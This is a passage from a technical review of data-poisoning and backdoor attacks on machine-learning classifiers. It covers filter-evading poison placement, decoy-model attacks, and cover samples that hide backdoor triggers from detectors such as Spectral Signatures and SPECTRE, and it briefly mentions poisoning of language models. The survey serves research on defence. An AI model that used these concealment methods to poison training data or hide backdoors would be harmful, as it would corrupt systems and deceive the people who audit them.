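Updating the reference statistics more gradually slows an attacker but doesn't reduce how far they can eventually move the mean. Suppose that after each batch the detector moves its mean only a tenth of the way towards the mean of the new data. With 30% poison, the mean now covers 7% of its remaining distance to the limit per batch, instead of 70%, but the limit is still 4.29. The detector also adapts more slowly to genuine changes. Kravchik and colleagues cite a test at the same water plant in which a detector trained on old data became useless as the process drifted.

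The extra time helps if the defender uses it to look for signs of poisoning, such as a rise in false alarms. If the clean data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the original filter rejects about 0.3% of clean points. Once the mean has moved by 1.29, it rejects about 4%, nearly all from the side opposite the poison. An operator who investigates alarms could notice this and stop the updates.

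*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* gives formal bounds on poisoning a detector that measures distance from a continually updated average. Poisoning works well if nothing restricts the attacker, but a defender can make it arbitrarily difficult by limiting the attacker's share of the traffic or by enforcing a maximum false positive rate.

A defender could also compare the current statistics with those from several months ago. Growth of 5% looks small in any one week but compounds to 16% after three. But honest data also drift, as the real Abilene records did, so the defender can't tell from the size of a change alone what caused it.

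### Would robust averages help?

Using the median instead of the mean solves the problem of the discarded points at 300. If these points make up 1% of the class and the clean data follow the same bell curve, they move the median by about 0.01 and the mean by 3.

Using the median instead of the mean helps less against poison that stays within the filter's limits. With 30% poison, the attacker can move the median by 0.57, so the furthest point the filter accepts is at 3.57, compared with 4.29 when it uses the mean. With 3% poison, the furthest accepted point is at 3.04 with the median and 3.09 with the mean.

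Taking the median of each feature separately can make the centroid easier to corrupt than taking the mean. Suppose there are 784 independent features, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean point lies 28 from the centroid. Poison with a value of 0.6 on every feature lies only 16.8 away, so an L2 filter would not remove it. If it makes up 30% of the class, it moves the mean by 5 but the median by 16, because it shifts the median of every feature.

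ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues propose for their network detector, considers all the features together. It centres the data on the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. It then looks for the directions in which the data vary most, measuring variation by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. It also sets its alarm threshold with robust statistics. A few periods of extreme traffic therefore have much less influence on its model of normal traffic.

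*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares the original detector with ANTIDOTE. The two perform similarly on clean data, but when the attacker who sees one hub adds 10% extra traffic, the original detector becomes significantly worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Both remain moderately vulnerable on one route, the link at Washington.

Steinhardt and colleagues point to newer estimators with proofs that cover data with many features. They caution that the proofs hold only for particular algorithms and give little indication of the error to expect on a given dataset.

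### Would a trusted reference set help?

Computing the averages only from trusted examples avoids the problem and takes far fewer examples than training the model, but an average from a small sample has sampling error. With 100 trusted examples and a standard deviation of 1, the measured mean is typically off by about 0.1. In the one-dimensional example, 3% poison moves the mean by 0.09 and 30% moves it by 1.29. A small trusted set therefore helps a lot against heavy poisoning but may not help against light poisoning.

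The set also has to stay up to date, or the filter will eventually apply an outdated standard. But refreshing it from recent data gives a patient attacker another chance to poison the set.

A filter can fail even when its averages are accurate. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested the filter with the true class averages, or centroids, on the IMDB dataset of 25,000 reviews, which a classifier sorts into positive and negative. Poison equal to only 3% of the clean set raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23%, although it could not influence the filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the centroids of the two classes lie close together. This leaves many places where a harmful point can pass as normal.

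## How much harm can be done by points that all pass a known filter?

An attacker can treat a filter's limits as fixed and search for the most harmful points inside them. The IMDB result shows that this can do serious damage without corrupting the filter, even when the poison equals only 3% of the clean set. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks of this kind and tested them against the five standard filters. The attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, but they hardly affected a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens.

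### Filters that a small cluster can fool

Koh and colleagues offer a rough guide that divides filters by how strongly a few added points can change the filters' scores. By this guide, a small cluster of added points can get past the k-NN, SVD and loss filters, but not the L2 and slab filters.

Six points are enough to fool the k-NN filter with $k = 5$. If they lie within 0.01 of one another and 100 units from the nearest clean point, each has five neighbours within 0.01 and so scores at most 0.01, probably less than any clean point. If the attacker uses only five points, the fifth neighbour of each is a clean point and the score jumps to 100 or more. (Five would be enough if the filter counted each point as its own nearest neighbour.)

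The SVD filter treats as normal the few directions in which the data's squared coordinates have the largest sums. Thirty points that each lie 10 units from the origin, in 30 unrelated directions, add 100 to the sum for each direction. If all 30 lie in the same place, they add 3,000 to the sum for one direction, and the filter is far more likely to treat that direction as normal.

Clustering also gets poisoned points past the loss filter, which trains a model on all the data and then removes points with high loss. One isolated point has little effect on that model, but 30 points in the same place add 30 times as much to the training loss if the model gets them wrong. Training therefore adjusts the model to fit them, so their loss is low and the filter keeps them.

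The L2 and slab filters rely on class averages, which 3% poison barely moves, so each poisoned point has to lie within their limits.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the set of poisoned points $D_p$ that does the most damage, subject to the filter accepting every point:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F} \; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

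As before, $F$ is the set of points the filter accepts, $D_c$ is the clean data and $L$ is the total loss. The number of poisoned points is fixed, here at 3% of the clean set. The second expression describes the defender's training. It makes the problem hard because the attacker has to train a model on a set of points to find out how much damage they would do.

Koh and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the filter removes no clean points, and they compute its limits from the clean data alone. But in their tests, the defender computed the limits from the poisoned data. Updating the limits as the poison moved made the attack on the spam detector only slightly stronger. The simplification fails with more poison. With 30% poison in the digit data, one of their attacks raised the error by 1.1 percentage points with fixed limits and by 7.5 points with updated ones.

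### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poison does not weaken an attack on two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression, when there are two classes. If an attacker can produce a model with some set of accepted points, they can also produce it with at most the same number of points at just two locations, one for each class.

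The theorem requires the accepted region for each class to be convex, meaning that if the filter accepts two points, it also accepts every point on the line between them. The L2, slab, SVD and loss filters meet this condition. The k-NN filter does not, but two tight clusters pass it anyway.

The proof relies on the fact that training ends when the pulls of all the training points on the model balance (the gradients of the loss sum to zero). Poison therefore affects the final model only through its total pull. In a support vector machine, a point that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin exerts no pull. Any other point exerts a pull proportional to its position $x$, with a sign that depends on its label. So if two poisoned points of the same class, at (2, 0) and (4, 6), both exert a pull, their total pull equals that of two copies of their average, (3, 3). Convexity guarantees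 that the filter accepts the average, which also exerts a pull. The attacker can therefore replace all the poison in each class with copies of its average.

In logistic regression, a point's pull also depends on how badly the model fits it, so the proof uses a weighted average and shows that the number of copies needed never exceeds the number of original points. The number of copies may be a fraction, which matters little when there are many. For a support vector machine with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ locations are enough, which is 90 for the ten digits.

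The theorem also makes the search much easier. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, each represented by 5,116 word counts. Placing 124 poisoned emails separately means choosing about 634,000 numbers, while placing them at two locations means choosing about 10,000.

The theorem relies on two assumptions that real attacks can violate. The first is that the filter's limits stay fixed, but moving the poison to two locations changes them slightly, usually in the attacker's favour. The second is that the average of two valid examples is also valid. If one email contains a word once and another doesn't contain it, their average contains it 0.5 times, which is impossible in a real email. Koh and colleagues round such values up or down at random, which scatters the poison a little and makes some of it easier to catch.

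### Choosing the damaged model first

Two of the three attacks start from *decoy parameters*, the parameters of a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. A good decoy makes many errors on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well, because 3% poison could not make training produce a model that fitted the clean data badly. The attacker finds candidate decoys by training models on the clean data together with mislabelled test examples.

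The **influence attack**, which doesn't use a decoy, uses an influence function to estimate how slightly moving each poisoned location would change the test loss. It then moves the location in the most harmful direction, bringing it back whenever it leaves the region the filter accepts. This is slow, and the search can stop at a mediocre location because every small move from there reduces the damage.

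The **KKT attack** starts with a decoy model and looks for two locations where poisoned points would cancel the clean data's gradient at that model. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe when a solution is optimal. Because the attacker chooses the final model in advance, they do not have to retrain for each set of locations.

The **min-max attack** extends the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the point that the current model fits worst among those the filter accepts. When there is little poison, the trained model may still misclassify these points, so they do little harm and the loss filter catches them. The min-max attack therefore considers only points that the decoy would fit well.

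Decoys are effective against the loss filter because it scores the data with a model trained on the poison. If the attack works, this model resembles the decoy, and the poison has a low loss. On the spam data, the loss filter limited the min-max attack to 10% error without decoys, but the attack reached 23.7% with them.

### What the attacks achieved

Koh and colleagues trained support vector machines on data to which the attacker had added 3% poison. They ran each filter separately, and each filter removed 5% of every class. For each attack, the table gives the error under the filter that worked best against it.

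| Attack | Error on Enron emails | Error on IMDB reviews | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Clustering was essential to these results. When the influence attack placed its points separately, the loss and SVD filters removed many of them and held the error to 11%. Control over the emails' content also mattered. An attack that only mislabelled real emails raised the error by about 2 percentage points, even with just the L2 filter in place.

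Adding 3% poison can raise error by 21 points because a support vector machine minimises a loss that keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. The loss equals 1 for a point on the boundary, so a poisoned email with a loss of 20 counts as much as 20 clean emails on the boundary. If training minimised the number of mistakes instead, adding 124 poisoned emails would cause at most 124 extra mistakes on the 4,137 clean training emails, or 3%, since any model with more would make more mistakes in total than the original one. Support vector machines use the loss because minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard.

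The L2 filter was indispensable because, without a limit on distance, an attacker could give a single point an enormous loss and change the model at will. The slab filter reduced the error by a few more percentage points on every dataset. Without it, the influence attack reached 4% error on the digits with only 1% poison. The loss filter reduced the error on the spam data by a few percentage points, mainly because random rounding sometimes gave a poisoned email a high loss. The k-NN and SVD filters contributed almost nothing.

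Using stronger regularisation as a defence generally led to higher error under the L2 filter when Koh and colleagues tested it on the spam data, even though penalising large parameters limits how much any single point can change the model. The filter removed the same points each time, so the difference came from training, because a more restricted model can't fit both the poison and the clean data and therefore fits the clean data worse. With a tenth of the regularisation that the attacker expected, error fell below 10% under the influence attack, although it still reached 22% under the min-max attack.

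Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter, because the model no longer fitted some of the poison. An earlier study of image classifiers also found that stronger regularisation made attacks less effective, but it used no filter and had few training examples relative to the number of features. A defender can't assume that either stronger or weaker regularisation is safe.

### Why some datasets resist

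The same amount of poison that ruined the spam detector barely affected the digit classifier. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They ran four attacks, including all three from Koh and colleagues, on linear classifiers without a filter. The attacks did similar damage on any given dataset, but the damage varied enormously between datasets.

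Two ratios largely explain the pattern, both measured along the direction in which the clean classifier separates the classes. The first is the gap between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. When it is high, the attacker has to move the boundary a long way before it reaches many clean points. The second is the same gap divided by the full range in which the attacker may place points. When it is low, a poisoned point can lie very far on the wrong side and have a very high loss.

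| Dataset | Error without poison | Points added by 3% poison | Gap / spread | Gap / permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

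For Enron, the range the filter permits is about 100 times the gap between the classes. A defender could not have predicted the damage from the classifier's error without poisoning. Removing the 3% of emails nearest the boundary lowered that error to 0.2% but did not make the model any harder to poison. The Adult classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time even without poisoning, but it was hard to make worse.

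Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues excluded the test points that the clean classifier already misclassified. When they included all test points, Adult's gap-to-spread ratio fell from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's.

The table shows only a correlation, but Suya and colleagues also changed the permitted range directly. Pixel values in the digit images run from 0 to 1. When they let the attacker use values up to 10 and left the real images unchanged, the damage to the classifier of ones and sevens rose from 2.4 points to 15.6.

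Filters work by narrowing this range. They helped more where the data were already harder to poison. Together, the L2 and slab filters cut the damage to the spam detector by only a fifth, from 31.9 points to 25.6. For ones and sevens with 10% poison, they cut it from 7.7 points to 1.0.

A defender may be able to separate the classes further by using better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from a series of neural networks. As the networks improved, the classes moved further apart and the attacks did less damage. The networks had been trained on clean data, so this defence relies on the source of the features being clean.

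A dataset that resists every known attack could still be vulnerable to a better one. For ones and sevens without a filter, the best attack tested at 3% poison caused 3.6% error, but Suya and colleagues could only rule out errors above about 20%. Some of the attacks on Enron also became weaker as the attacker added more poison. The best possible attack never would, so the damage measured there may be an underestimate.

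### What the attacker has to know

When Koh and colleagues withheld the test set from the attacker, the attacks on the spam detector became weaker but did not fail. The min-max attack caused 19.0% error instead of 23.7%, the KKT attack 16.5% instead of 22.6%, and the influence attack 10.9% instead of 18.3%. They expected that an attacker with a similar dataset would do almost as well as one with the real clean data if the training set was large, but they did not test this.

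An attacker's knowledge of the test set can inflate the measured error on small datasets. On Dogfish, which has more features than training images, Suya and colleagues found that 3% poison raised the error on the known test images to 31.8%, but only to 6.5% on the clean training images. The attack had exploited peculiarities of those test images. That would suit an attacker who wants a few specific inputs misclassified, but the error on the known test images is a poor guide to the error on new ones.

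The attacks were more sensitive to details of training. When the defender used a different loss function, or stopped after one pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. The decoy no longer matched the model that the defender trained, so some of the poison had a high loss. A defender could exploit this by choosing the loss function at random and keeping the choice secret. An attacker could respond with poison that stays well below the expected threshold, though it would probably do less damage.

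If an attack uses only two locations, deleting duplicates would remove exact copies, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each one without breaking up the cluster. The defender would then have to delete near-duplicates, which would also remove genuine spam, because it often arrives in large batches of almost identical messages. None of the five filters scores a group higher for being unusually dense. A filter that did might catch these attacks, though the attacker could then spread the poison over more clusters.

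Human inspection could also catch some of this poison. For email data, the attacks produce word counts that may not correspond to any sensible email. For Dogfish, Koh and colleagues let the features take any value, so a poisoned point's features may not match any actual image. A real attacker is more restricted, because they have to submit emails or images.

### Do such attacks work on neural networks?

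The two-location theorem does not apply to a neural network trained from scratch. The network's features change during training, so a poisoned image's effect on training keeps changing too, and averaging two images does not average their effects. The theorem does apply when a developer keeps an existing network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its features, provided the attacker can find real inputs with the required features.

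In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied targeted clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 images and looked for the smallest subset of the 500 poisoned images that was enough for the attack to succeed. That subset contained about 90% of the poisoned images when only the last layer was trained, but only 8% when the whole network was trained from scratch. Small changes to an image can rarely make it influence the training of a whole network in the way the attack needs.

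Removing the training examples with the highest loss mostly discarded clean images and left many of the effective poisoned ones in place. Yang and colleagues found that the effective images could instead be distinguished by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's parameters, which became isolated early in training. Each poisoned image starts as a different ordinary image and moves towards the target along its own path, so the gradients of the effective ones resemble neither one another nor those of their class. A filter that repeatedly removed such isolated examples stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly.

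This is the opposite of what happens with the linear classifiers, where the most effective poison sits in tight clusters. The difference helps the defender, but the main attacks in these tests predate the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to give several poisoned images similar pulls, much as six nearby points protect one another from the k-NN filter. That may be difficult if each image has to look normal.

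More recent work suggests that an attacker may not need to know which filter the defender uses. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and balances damage against a general measure of how detectable each point is. The attacks got past leading defences for both linear models and neural networks. In some cases the defended model performed worse than one with no defence.

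Attacks of this type use more poisoned points, each of which does less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is realistic when the data come from sensors, because an attacker who can compromise one device can often compromise many of the same model with little extra effort. If so, the 3% limit that Koh and colleagues chose may be too low. Many of the defences also rely on knowing how much of the data is poisoned, which a real defender doesn't know. The proposed alternative, BayesClean, avoids this by comparing each point with the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It did better than earlier defences when the poisoned points were both hard to detect and numerous.

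In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of poison for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data. They recommend inspecting the trained model as well.

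## Can a backdoor be hidden from filters that look inside the trained network?

A trigger can be as small as a single pixel, which makes it hard to detect by comparing images pixel by pixel. But a network trained on the poisoned data responds strongly to the trigger, and several filters look for that response inside the network. They remove most of the poison in many ordinary backdoor attacks. An attacker can evade these filters by adding cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. This takes more poison and usually makes the backdoor less reliable.

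### Why poisoned images stand out inside the network

A network that classifies images converts each image into a list of numbers, called its *latent representation*, which the last layer uses to choose the class. The list has 64 numbers in one small network that researchers often use and over 1,000 in some others. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar lists, so a defender can treat each list as a point and look for clusters.

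Suppose an attacker adds a yellow square to pictures of cats and labels them as dogs. Only the square supports that label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly enough to outweigh the cat's features. It then classifies both real dogs and cats with yellow squares as dogs, but from different features, so its internal representations of them differ. Within the class "dog", the payload samples (the cats with squares) often form a separate cluster. Researchers call this *latent separation*.

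Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how far a trigger can override the rest of an image. They added a trigger to 200 traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and mislabelled them. The trained network gave the attacker's label to 55% of triggered signs from all classes and to 99% of random pictures that carried the trigger but showed no traffic sign.

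### Four filters that look for the second cluster

**Spectral Signatures** is the filter that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed in a paper of the same name. They train a network on all the data, subtract the average representation of each class from every member of that class, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. If $R(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and $\bar{R}$ is the class average, the score is

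$$s(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Spectral Signatures removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times the expected maximum number of poisoned images, and trains a new network on the rest. It removes points that lie far along the class's main direction, because a separate cluster of poison stretches the class that way, whereas the SVD filter removes points that lie far outside the main directions.

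Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the poison almost completely if the averages of the clean and poisoned representations are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the combined class and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. The required gap grows as the share of poison shrinks, from about 11σ at 5% to about 35σ at 0.5%. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, at most 24 remained after filtering in all but one run. In that run 57 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

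*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced **Activation Clustering**, which compresses each representation to ten numbers and splits every class into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one is poisoned. A very small cluster or a wide gap between the two is suspicious. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it classified the excluded images. It usually assigned clean images to their given label and poisoned ones to the class they really showed.

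When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, this method sorted almost 100% of the images correctly, compared with 59% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels instead. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around the filter, because an attacker who does not control training would have to make poisoned images resemble the target class inside a network the attacker had never seen. Tang and colleagues found a way around it the following year and proposed a new filter in the same paper.

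That filter, **SCAn**, compares each class with all the others. It treats an image's representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that variation follows the same pattern in every class and estimates this pattern from a small clean set. It then uses a statistical test to check whether one identity or two better explain each class. If two fit much better, the class probably contains images that belong to another class.

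**SPECTRE**, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), handles cases where natural variation exceeds the effect of the poison. Suppose the clean images of a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Poison makes up 2% of the class and lies 8 units out in the second direction. The total variance is 98 in the first direction and about 2.2 in the second. Spectral Signatures would therefore score images along the first direction, where the poison scores almost zero, and remove clean images instead.

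The defender can first rescale each direction by the standard deviation of the clean images, a step called whitening. The variances become about 1 and 2.2, and the direction of the poison stands out. But if the defender rescales by the standard deviation of the combined data, both variances become exactly 1 and masking hides the poison again. SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and spread of the clean data with robust statistics. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a case in which filtering without robust estimates leaves a higher share of poison than before filtering.

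### Some triggers separate poorly anyway

Some attacks produce little latent separation even without cover samples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the attacker hides the trigger from anyone who inspects the training images. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Spectral Signatures could remove 135 images, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned ones. *Just Rotate it* (2022) found that when the trigger is a rotation of the whole image, the separation depended on the network's random starting values. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 separate poorly, although Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in tests that included such triggers.

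Abbasi and colleagues find that older filters work well against a fixed patch but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image. SPECTRE does better, and in later tests on CIFAR-10 it removed nearly all the poisoned examples from two attacks with varying triggers.

### How cover samples hide the payload

Cover samples make the trigger a less reliable guide to the label. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to images from all ten classes of a dataset, where each class is equally common. The attacker gives half of these images the target label (the payload samples) and leaves the other half with their true labels (the cover samples). A tenth of the cover samples already belong to the target class, so 55% of the triggered images carry the target label. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify the other 45%. To fit the training data, the network also has to use the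 ordinary content of each image, which brings the representations of the payload samples closer to those of clean images.

Tang and colleagues built a backdoor that works only on images from one class by taking all the payload samples from that class and the cover samples from others. When payload samples made up 2% of a set of traffic signs and cover samples only 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97% of signs from the chosen class and 12% of signs from other classes. In tests with more cover samples, Activation Clustering could no longer distinguish the target class from clean ones, but the attacker has to give up a trigger that works on images from every class.

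Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that this attack still leaves a visible gap when developers randomly flip and crop their training images, as they commonly do. They used a trigger that works on images from any class, and chose at random which triggered images kept their original labels. The network therefore can't learn a simple rule about which classes the trigger affects.

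Cover samples also weaken the backdoor, because they train the network to often ignore the trigger. Qi and colleagues compensate by putting weaker, more varied versions of the trigger in the training data and using the full trigger to attack the finished model. The full trigger produces a stronger response than the versions the network learned to ignore. The variety also makes the payload samples cluster less tightly.

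### What the filters removed

Qi and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on CIFAR-10, one that blends a faint picture into the whole image and one that adds small patches. Each attack in the table used 150 payload samples, 0.3% of the training set. The attacks by Tang and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues also used cover samples. In each pair, the first figure is the percentage of payload samples that the filter removed, and the second is the attack success rate after retraining.

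| | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Tang and colleagues | Qi and colleagues, blend | Qi and colleagues, patch | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – / 99.9 | – / 89.0 | – / 96.5 | – / 76.5 | – / 97.5 | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0 / 1.3 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 100 / 1.1 | 0 / 87.8 | 33.1 / 65.2 | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 97.5 | 0–7.1% |
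| SCAn | 99.1 / 1.0 | 0 / 87.8 | 100 / 0.5 | 0 / 78.2 | 0 / 97.5 | 0–4.9% |
| SPECTRE | 100 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 100 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 69.0 | 0 / 94.8 | 0.2–0.5% |

SPECTRE provides the best evidence that the concealment worked. It removed at least 96% of the payload in all six earlier attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, but at most 7% in their own. Because it always removes 225 images here, it discards only 75 clean images if it finds all 150 payload samples, but 225 if it finds none.

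With 150 payload samples, Activation Clustering and SCAn missed the ordinary blended attack completely, so their failure against the version with cover samples is weak evidence that cover samples help. With 300 payload samples, Activation Clustering removed 85% of the ordinary attack's payload and SCAn removed 95%. Spectral Signatures found 63% of the payload in the attack by Tang and colleagues, but the remaining 37% was enough to keep the backdoor working almost perfectly.

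Qi and colleagues repeated the tests on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The last four columns give the percentage of payload samples removed.

| Dataset and attack | Payload, share of training set | Success without filter | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ordinary blend | 0.3% | 86.4% | 70.9 | 84.8 | 0 | 0 |
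| GTSRB, blend with cover | 0.3% | 82.2% | 43.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, ordinary patch | 0.5% | 99.5% | 100 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GTSRB, patch with cover | 0.5% | 63.1% | 74.4 | 0 | 35.6 | 0 |
| Imagenette, ordinary blend | 0.3% | 93.1% | 21.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Imagenette, blend with cover | 0.3% | 60.8% | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imagenette, ordinary patch | 1.0% | 98.3% | 70.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Imagenette, patch with cover | 1.0% | 85.7% | 14.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

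No filter removed more of the payload when the attacker used cover samples. On the photographs, SPECTRE removed all of the payload without cover samples and none with them. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE also missed the ordinary blended attack, so Activation Clustering gives the clearer comparison there.

### Where the filters still worked, and what concealment cost

Spectral Signatures removed 74% of the hidden patch attack on the traffic signs, but also discarded 25% of the clean data. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, VGG-16, it found more than half the payload in both of Qi and colleagues' attacks, while the other three filters found none. It found only about 3% with a third network, MobileNet-V2. A defender could therefore repeat the filtering with several kinds of network.

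The attacker also has to use little poison. With 1,000 payload samples, about 2% of CIFAR-10, the concealment worked much less well, because so many examples of the trigger made the network respond strongly to it despite the cover samples. But using less poison was not enough by itself. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary blended attack to 50 payload samples, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

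Changing one part of the blended attack at a time shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10:

| Varied, weaker triggers | Cover samples per payload sample | Success without filter | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Yes | 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| No | 1 | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Yes | 1 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Yes | 3 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

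Even when the triggers vary, SPECTRE finds two thirds of the payload if there are no cover samples. Adding cover samples reduces this to 7%, so in this case one group of poisoned points does hide another. With still more cover samples, SPECTRE finds none of the payload, but the backdoor weakens further. On CIFAR-10, cover samples weakened the patch attack less, lowering its success rate from 100% to 98.8% with the same triggers, although the attacker needed two cover samples for every payload sample.

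The payload samples still carry wrong labels, so a person who checked them might notice. They are also not completely hidden inside the network. Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary between the clean and poisoned representations, using knowledge of which samples were poisoned, and found that the two groups overlapped but still differed. An ordinary defender doesn't have that knowledge, but one who has confirmed a few poisoned images might be able to use the difference.

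### Detectors that do not wait for a cluster to form

The four filters train a network in the usual way and depend on poisoned and clean examples separating on their own. A defender can instead train a network to make the poison stand out. In *Towards a Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi and colleagues mix the suspect data with a few randomly labelled clean images. This prevents the network from learning how ordinary image content relates to labels, but leaves it able to learn the link between the trigger and the target class. Training examples that the network still classifies as labelled are therefore suspect.

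Cover samples hide the payload by forcing the network to use ordinary image content. This approach counters them because its random labels make that content useless. In the ten-class example, 55% of triggered images have the target label, compared with about 10% of all images, so the trigger still helps the network predict the label.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also uses a small clean set. It trains a network to fit the clean set well and the suspect data badly. These two aims roughly cancel out for clean images in the suspect data, while the poisoned images end up with a high loss. Like other filters that rely on a trusted reference set, both methods fail if an attacker can poison that set.

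Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a shallow side branch to the network during training and delete it afterwards, without trying to identify poisoned images. The branch learns simple links, such as the one between trigger and label, sooner than the main network does. With 10% of the data poisoned, this reduced attack success to about 1% or less for most of the ten attacks in their main tests. Those ten did not include the attack by Qi and colleagues. Cover samples might make this defence less effective, because they make the link between trigger and label harder for a shallow branch to learn.

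*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes a detector that examines the trained model instead of the training data. For each class, it searches for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in that class without resembling the class's normal features. Without those features, the model should have little confidence in a clean class, but the trigger still makes it confident in the backdoor's target class.

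The idea is exact for some linear classifiers. Training builds a clean class's weights from examples of that class, so an input at right angles to all those examples scores zero for the class. The target class's weights also include a contribution from the payload samples. If part of that contribution is at right angles to the clean examples, an input pointing in the same direction as that part gets a positive score. In a deep network, the detector can only approximate this by penalising similarity to features it learns from ten clean images per class.

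The best version of the detector found the backdoor and identified the correct target class in 98% of tests against the blended attack by Qi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack against their own method. They used parts of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", so that the trigger resembled the class's normal features. The detector still succeeded in at least 90% of tests, even when the dog's features were plainly visible in other images.

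In other tests, cover samples still helped the attacker, reducing detection of one patch attack from 96% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 58% on traffic signs. The detector also raised false alarms for clean models in 4% to 14% of tests. Because it examines models rather than training images, it can identify the suspect class but not which images to remove.

### Can a filter tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

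Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that helps to predict a label in the training set, and real data contain many such features. Suppose 300 pictures in a dataset show dogs with yellow tags on their collars. An attacker may have added them so that the trained network will classify anything with a yellow tag as a dog, or an animal shelter that tags its dogs may have submitted them in good faith. If the pictures and labels are identical in both cases, a filter that has only the dataset must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

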